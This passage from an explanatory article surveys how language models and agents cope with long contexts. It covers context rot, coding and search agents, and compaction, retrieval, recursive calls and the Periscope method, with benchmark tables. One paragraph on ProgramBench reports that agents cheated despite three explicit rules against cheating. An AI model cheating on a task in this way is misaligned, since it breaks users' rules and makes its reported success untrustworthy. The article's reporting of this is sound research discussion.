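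The perfect scores are still a great improvement. In January 2025, Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison that every model seemed to get confused beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens, failing to follow instructions or copy code correctly from the context. In June 2025, the commenter who introduced the term "context rot", also quoted by Willison, wrote that it began at around 100,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5, even with good context. The commenter wanted a way to go back and remove "poisonous tokens".

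OpenRouter's test can't show whether that last problem has gone away, because a program wrote the sessions and they contained none of the models' own mistakes. Answering the question about the billing folder is also easier than obeying the rule. The question mentions the folder, while an agent in the middle of a repair has to apply the rule without a prompt.

### Coding agents often work in short contexts

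An agent that fixes bugs in a large codebase may never have much of that codebase in its context. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The models worked through mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model run commands and adds each result to the context. GPT-5 nano fixed 31% of the bugs, DeepSeek-R1 30% and Qwen3 32B 15%. On average, sessions stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens.

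The failed sessions tended to be longer than the successful ones. The longer context may have made the model more error-prone, or hard bugs may just take longer and more often go unsolved. Raju and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations.

In a later test without the agent software, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-Coder 30B received 64,000 tokens of code, including every file that needed a change, and had to write the repair in a single response. GPT-5 nano fixed none of the bugs and Qwen3-Coder fixed 7%. Many of the repairs had wrong line numbers or referred to files that did not exist.

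Raju and colleagues conclude that agents succeed by dividing work into short steps, and that the models can't reason well over long code. The first conclusion has good support, but the comparison is weaker evidence for the second. Without the agent software, the model had a longer input, but it also couldn't run the code, see an error and try again. It had to produce a repair in a strict format at the first attempt. The study has no single-response test with a short input, which would show how much of the loss came from length. Its models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

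### Search agents give up too early

Search agents can fill a much larger context because each web page they read adds to it. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models (GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5 397B and MiniMax-M2.5) on three sets of hard search questions. The models had context windows of about 200,000 or 256,000 tokens and could take up to 100 turns.

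Accuracy dropped sharply as searches got longer. Wrong answers in short searches were mostly confident, but in long searches the models more often gave up or gave a wrong answer marked as unconfirmed in their reasoning. This happened long before their context windows were full. On BrowseComp, Qwen3.5 answered 35% of questions correctly, and 53% of its searches ended with it giving up or giving an unconfirmed wrong answer. It made only about 22 tool calls per question and never ran out of turns or context.

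Hard questions lead to both long searches and failure, which would produce some of this pattern even if length did no harm. But the models also gave up on questions that they answered correctly in at least four of five attempts. Xia and colleagues had another model label each step of GLM-4.7's searches as progress or struggle. Searches were more likely to end in giving up or in an unsure wrong answer when they had more struggling steps than others of similar length, and when they were longer than others with a similar share of struggling steps.

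The best evidence that the history itself does harm comes from experiments that change it. Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching lowered the share of such endings on BrowseComp only from 58.2% to 57.8%. For Qwen3.5, replacing the history with a summary at 32,000 tokens cut the share from 53% to 2% and raised accuracy from 35% to 47%. But 38% of searches then had the opposite problem and ended without any answer.

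This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in long calculations, where a history full of errors led to more errors. A model may give up because that is a likely continuation of a record of failed searches. Xia and colleagues studied only open models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually hide their models' reasoning. The leading closed models may behave differently.

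### Tasks that take people days

Despite these weaknesses, agents now complete very long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes evaluations of public models. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fall short of people on work that requires judgment and has no checkable answer.

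A model that can finish a long task may not finish it every time. An earlier set of METR tasks included 19 in software engineering that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, reports that as of February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. The post also describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect.

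A task that would take a person a week may not require a long context. A programming agent can save its progress in files, read only the parts it needs, and run tests to find out whether an earlier step went wrong. Much of the information it would otherwise have to keep in context is stored in the code on disk. These successes show that a model and its software can keep a project coherent for a long time, but not that the model could do so from one growing record of everything that had happened.

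Both the model and the software affect reliability, but their effects can be compared only in small experiments. With the same simple agent program, DeepSeek-R1 fixed twice as many bugs as Qwen3 32B, so that difference comes from the models. Xia and colleagues' results show the effects of changing the model and of changing the software. The table gives average accuracy over their three sets of search questions.

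| Model | Full history | Best method of managing the context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 54.4 | 64.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 51.8 | 60.4 |

Better software added 8.6 to 10.5 points, while the two models were only 2.6 points apart with the full history. The models are too similar in strength to show how much a far better one would add, and part of the software's gain came from letting the agents search for longer. Qwen3.5 did best when it handed parts of the search to helper agents, but this was the least effective of the seven methods for GLM-4.7, which suggests that a model has to be capable enough to use the more elaborate software well.

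## Can search, summaries or divided work replace a long window?

The software around a model can keep the context short by choosing what to include. Researchers and companies disagree about how much this reduces accuracy. Subquadratic, whose Savant model reads 4 million tokens, argues that retrieving, summarizing or deleting text "risks losing information before the model knows whether it needs it." The company concedes that going over a text repeatedly often produces better answers, but says this is slow and expensive. Savant starts answering a 4-million-token input after 45 seconds.

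Researchers at Nvidia take the opposite view in *You don't need long context*, arguing that most tasks need only a small part of the available text at any moment and that the rest makes every token more expensive. On the same chips, three open models cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

### How the alternatives work

Retrieval selects passages before the model reads them. In its usual form, a program splits the documents into chunks of a few hundred tokens, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers. When a question arrives, the program does the same with the question and scores each chunk *c* against the question *q* by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

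$$\text{similarity}(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{|q|\,|c|}$$

The highest-scoring chunks go into the prompt. An agent can also run its own searches. It looks for a keyword, reads the lines around each match, and searches again with names it found there, so it can recover from a poor first search.

Compaction shortens the history an agent has built up. When the context reaches a threshold, the software asks the model for a summary of its work, deletes the history and continues from the summary. An agent that produces a million tokens and compacts every 100,000 does this about ten times. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has a 60% chance of surviving all ten.

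Recursive language models, which Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab proposed in 2025, keep the input outside the window. The software loads the input as a variable in a programming session, and the model writes code to inspect it and calls itself on parts of it (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*). To find the most common complaint in a million tokens of customer emails, for example, the model could split the text into 50 parts, have a fresh copy of itself label the emails in each, and count the labels with a program. The original model would read only the instructions, some samples and the totals.

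Teams of agents divide the work in a similar way, but each agent can also use tools and make its own plan. A lead agent assigns the subtasks, each subagent works in its own window, and the lead reads only their reports. If ten subagents each read 200,000 tokens and write a 2,000-token report, the team covers 2 million tokens and the lead reads 20,000.

### Periodic summaries against full history

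The Nvidia researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of multi-step tasks. A simple agent program either kept the full history or compacted it at thresholds of 6,000 to 36,000 tokens. After each compaction, the model received the exact text of the original task along with its summary. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in four of these sets, with the full history and with the context limited to 48,000 or 16,000 tokens.

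| Test | Opus 4.5, full | 48,000 | 16,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol, full | 48,000 | 16,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs) | 70.0 | 73.6 | 68.8 | 84.4 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (bugs) | 66.3 | 68.0 | 64.3 | 79.3 | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 47.2 | 50.6 | 48.3 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 85.4 |
| FRAMES (search in Wikipedia) | 81.0 | 79.7 | 79.6 | 90.2 | 88.7 | 87.1 |

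On the other two tests, which involve simulated customers and software tools, compaction never lowered scores by more than 1.1 points. Full history scored consistently higher only on FRAMES, where each answer combines facts from 2 to 15 articles. Its lead ranged from only 1.3 points, or about 11 of the 824 questions, to 3.7 points, but it beat all four compaction settings with both models.

The researchers also tried compacting after every action. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 scored 70.2, about the same as with its full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 2 points. Short contexts hurt smaller open models more. With a 16,000-token limit, all five that the researchers tested scored lower on SWE-bench Verified, and Qwen3 Coder Next fell from 53.0 to 3.6, mostly because its wordy steps left little room for progress between summaries.

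*You don't need long context* estimates that compaction made these tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper, but a customer would not see this saving at current prices. Based on measurements of open models, the estimate assumes that a token costs a fifth of its list price when the context stays under 16,000 tokens. On SWE-bench Verified with that limit, GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens cost $203 at list prices, compared with $168 for full history. The paper reports a fifth of the $203, or $41. At list prices, compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's costs in 21 of 22 settings and lowered Opus 4.5's in 15 of 22. With compaction, the model rereads fewer cached tokens, which are already cheap, but it usually has to process new input and output tokens, which cost more. The saving is more relevant to someone who runs a model on their own chips.

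### Keyword search against reading everything

For long inputs, the researchers stored the documents as files and told the agent to read only what it needed. In one example, the agent had to translate a sentence from Kalamang using a grammar of about a million characters. It searched for a word from the sentence, got a line number, and read 36 lines around it. The table compares this method, which used contexts of at most 16,000 tokens, with the researchers' baseline of giving the model the full input.

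| Test | Opus 4.5, full input | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.6 Sol, full input | GPT-5.6 Sol, search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| LOONG (reports, legal cases, papers) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| RULER, 256,000 and 500,000 tokens | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

Search also did as well or better on two other needle-style tests. But shorter contexts may not explain all of these gains. The RULER inputs were longer than Opus 4.5's window of 200,000 tokens, so the model could not have read them whole. GPT-5.6 Sol had a large enough window and gained just as much, but the agents also had command-line tools, which can find or count words in a file without the model reading it.

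The agents also wrote far more. On LOONG, GPT-5.6 Sol produced fewer than 100 tokens per question when it received the full documents and about 8,600 when it searched, so some of its 3-point gain could come from the extra reasoning. On LongBench v2, the baseline used only about 18,000 new input tokens per question with GPT-5.6 Sol, although most of the test's texts are longer than 32,000 tokens. The baseline therefore seems to have read selectively too, which would explain why the scores are so close.

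The results are good evidence that a capable agent with a search tool can answer most of these questions from a short context, but weaker evidence that it does better than the same model reading everything and reasoning for just as long.

### What summaries lose

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses from compaction. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had one of 12 models summarize the history to a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary. It finished only 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summaries, which Claude Opus 5 wrote.

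The conditions were harsher than in the Nvidia tests. Some coding histories had only about 2,300 tokens, which left about 230 for the summary. The agent also had to finish in no more actions than the successful run had needed from that point, and over 90% of the failed runs used up their actions. Even an agent with its full history might sometimes need more, so the lost 43% is not all due to compaction.

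The effect of compaction depended on where the agent's progress was stored. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that the 12 models finished with no history and with a summary.

| Point of compaction | Search, no history | Search, summary | Coding, no history | Coding, summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% of the way | 26.9 | 52.9 | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| 50% | 15.4 | 42.6 | 58.1 | 72.7 |
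| 75% | 7.4 | 34.6 | 71.9 | 86.1 |

A coding agent's edits stay in the files, so even an agent with no memory can continue from them, but a search agent's findings exist only in its context. The later that context is compacted, the more findings the summary has to preserve. This fits the Nvidia results, in which the search test FRAMES was the only test where keeping the full history always worked best.

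Summaries can also turn an open question into a conclusion, which Chen and colleagues call premature commitment. Suppose an agent has noted that a paper's author might be a Dr. Novak, but that the dates don't fit yet. If the summary lists Dr. Novak as the author, the agent has no reason to check the dates. Among failed runs, this error appeared in 57% of those where the agent stopped early with a wrong or incomplete result, and in 46% of those where it ran out of actions. Agents repeated completed work more often when a summary left out an important fact. The labels, mostly assigned by GPT-5.6 Sol, cover only failed runs, so the percentages don't show how often each error causes a failure.

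The summary instructions may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Chen and colleagues asked for a concise summary that preserved key facts, decisions and tool results. For coding tasks, the Nvidia researchers also asked the model to separate observations from unverified ideas, list failed approaches and name the next command. They found that the best summaries were briefs for the remaining work rather than accounts of what had happened.

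An agent can score well after compaction even when the summary has dropped some of its instructions. Salle and colleagues tested agents on long programming and research tasks, with compaction thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The choice of threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But on ProgramBench, where the task sets three rules against cheating, the first summary lacked about one rule on average and the tenth lacked about two, even though the prompt explicitly asked the models to keep such constraints. GPT-5.4's summaries lacked 1.8 of the three rules on average, and Opus 4.6's lacked 0.5. The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so the missing rules don't explain it.

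Summaries lost real users' instructions in a similar pattern. In 44 coding sessions, they dropped 6% of requests for features, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often reconstruct a requested feature from its half-finished code, but it can't tell from the code that the user said not to touch, for example, the billing folder.

Saving the whole history to a file did not raise scores in these tests, even though the summary gave the file's location. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a test of replicating research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent that has forgotten a rule may not know to look for it.

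### Dividing the input

Summaries work very badly when the answer depends on nearly all of the input. In tests by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, cited by Salle and colleagues, a GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of search questions, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where almost every line of the input matters. Recursive models, which can give every line to some copy of themselves, outperformed the compaction agent in those tests.

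Dividing a text can still separate facts that belong together. Suppose ten agents each read 100 of 1,000 documents, look for contradictions and report to a lead agent. There are 499,500 possible pairs of documents, but the agents can compare only 49,500 of them, about 10%. The lead agent can find contradictions in the other pairs only if the reports include both conflicting details. Splitting the documents by topic would help if most contradictions were between documents on the same topic.

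The order of the work also matters. In Chain of Agents, an older method, each agent reads one part of the text and passes a summary to the next. Eltahir, Obayd and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Periscope* with Qwen3.5 4B on LongBench v2. It scored 32.0, compared with 41.9 for a single reading of up to 131,000 tokens. An early agent must decide what to pass on before any agent has read the later parts. Subagents that work independently avoid this problem, and a lead agent can send them back with new questions. Anthropic now tests such teams separately, and its system card for Mythos 5 includes multi-agent versions of BrowseComp and ProgramBench.

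### Periscope

Periscope lets an existing model choose its own passages from a text far longer than its window. It splits the text into *N* chunks of 500 tokens and arranges them in a *K* × *K* grid, where *K* is √*N* rounded up. The model then answers the user's multiple-choice question once for each row, which contains *K* consecutive chunks, and once for each column, which contains every *K*-th chunk.

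The possible answers include "Unsure". For each answer *y*, the score of a row or column is

$$\ell(y)=\log p(y)-\log p(\text{Unsure})$$

A chunk's score is its row's score plus its column's score, for the answer that makes the sum largest. Suppose a text has nine chunks and the evidence is in chunk 6. The table shows hypothetical scores for the right answer, with row and column scores in brackets.

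| | Column 1 (0.2) | Column 2 (0.5) | Column 3 (3.0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 (0.4) | Chunk 1: 0.6 | Chunk 2: 0.9 | Chunk 3: 3.4 |
| Row 2 (2.5) | Chunk 4: 2.7 | Chunk 5: 3.0 | Chunk 6: 5.5 |
| Row 3 (0.1) | Chunk 7: 0.3 | Chunk 8: 0.6 | Chunk 9: 3.1 |

Only row 2 and column 3 contain the evidence, and they cross at chunk 6. For a million tokens, the grid has 45 rows and 45 columns, so the model answers 90 requests of up to 22,500 tokens each. It then reads the 45 highest-scoring chunks together and gives its final answer. With a window of *W* tokens and chunks of *c* tokens, the method can handle texts of up to about *W*²/*c* tokens, or 2 million for a window of 32,000.

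Eltahir and colleagues used LongBench v2 to compare this with other ways of choosing the text. The chosen chunks totaled about 9,000 tokens on average.

| What the model read | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As much as fits, at the best window size | 41.9 | 55.9 |
| Chunks chosen by Periscope | 41.9 | 52.7 |
| Chunks chosen by embedding similarity | 35.8 | 45.5 |
| Random chunks | 33.0 | – |

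Ordinary embedding retrieval lost 6 points with the smaller model and 10 with the larger one. Periscope lost nothing with the smaller model and 3 points with the larger. It did worst on questions about several documents, where the 27B model scored 44.8 with Periscope and 53.6 when it read as much as fit. On the 33 texts of more than a million tokens, Periscope scored higher, with 57.6 compared with 51.5 for reading the first 262,000 tokens, but the difference is only two questions. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

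Periscope saves memory at any length, but it saves time only on very long texts because the model reads everything twice. For the 4B model, the short requests took about as long as reading the whole text at once at 131,000 tokens, and less than a quarter of the time at a million. At 4.5 million tokens, the 27B model would need a 296-gigabyte KV cache to read the text at once, while each short request needs 3.1 gigabytes. The method works only for questions with a fixed set of answers, so it can't write a summary.

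### Putting old text back into the window

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) describes a method that retrieves stored keys and values rather than text. In RoPE, only the slow-rotating pairs still matter beyond a few thousand tokens, and these encode just the rough region. The software can therefore move a distant passage's keys to another position within the trained range, and the model can still find the passage.

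The most recent 8,192 tokens stay at their true positions. The software copies the keys and values of older tokens to the computer's main memory and builds an index of unusual words and the sentences around them. When a request arrives, the software looks up the unusual words in it and loads the matching sentences into a reserved area of 16,384 positions. The model processes the request only after this step, because sentences loaded later can't affect how it has already processed the request. If the model writes another unusual word in its answer, the software loads the sentences for that word and has the model process the request and the partial answer again.

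Oskin applied this to Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have windows of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, without changing their weights. The models found a hidden seven-digit code in 99 or 100 of 100 texts at every length tested, up to a million tokens. When the text contained three similar codes, they returned the right one 88 to 100 times out of 100. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, Llama scored 70.8 with this method, 69.9 with full attention and 14.8 with only the most recent tokens. It also generated text about 1.7 times as fast as with full attention. At 32,000 tokens, Mistral scored 67.8, compared with 75.5 with full attention, and its accuracy on two-step questions fell from 91% to 66%.

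The method can find only passages that share an unusual word with the request or with the answer so far, so it misses passages that the question merely describes. Full attention had much the same weakness. Finding a passage by description worked 95% of the time at the front of the window, but at most 16% at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, even in a 70B model. This resembles the NoLiMa results, where accuracy fell steeply once the question and the evidence shared no words.

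### Which tasks suit which approach

Search suits questions whose evidence lies in a few passages that an agent can recognize, such as a notice period in a large archive of contracts. It is usually cheaper than reading the whole archive and, with a capable agent, probably about as accurate. A single embedding search is more likely to miss the evidence, especially if the question and the evidence use different words. Search is a poor way to establish that something is missing, because it may fail only because the agent chose the wrong words.

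Compaction suits long projects that leave their results in files, especially programming with tests. The software should repeat the task and the user's rules word for word after each compaction rather than rely on the summary to preserve them. In research, the agent should also write down its findings with their sources and mark which ones it has confirmed. If these notes would be nearly as long as the history, keeping the history is better.

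Recursive calls and teams suit large inputs whose parts need the same treatment and are mostly independent, such as classifying 50,000 complaints or checking each file in a codebase for one kind of bug. They also suit searches that can follow several leads at once.

A long window is most useful when any part of the text may bear on any other and nobody can tell in advance which parts will matter. Examples are finding contradictions in a long contract and judging whether a novel's ending fits its beginning. Accuracy also falls most with length on these tasks, so a careful user might have the model read the whole text, then check each suspected contradiction in a new context that contains only the two passages.
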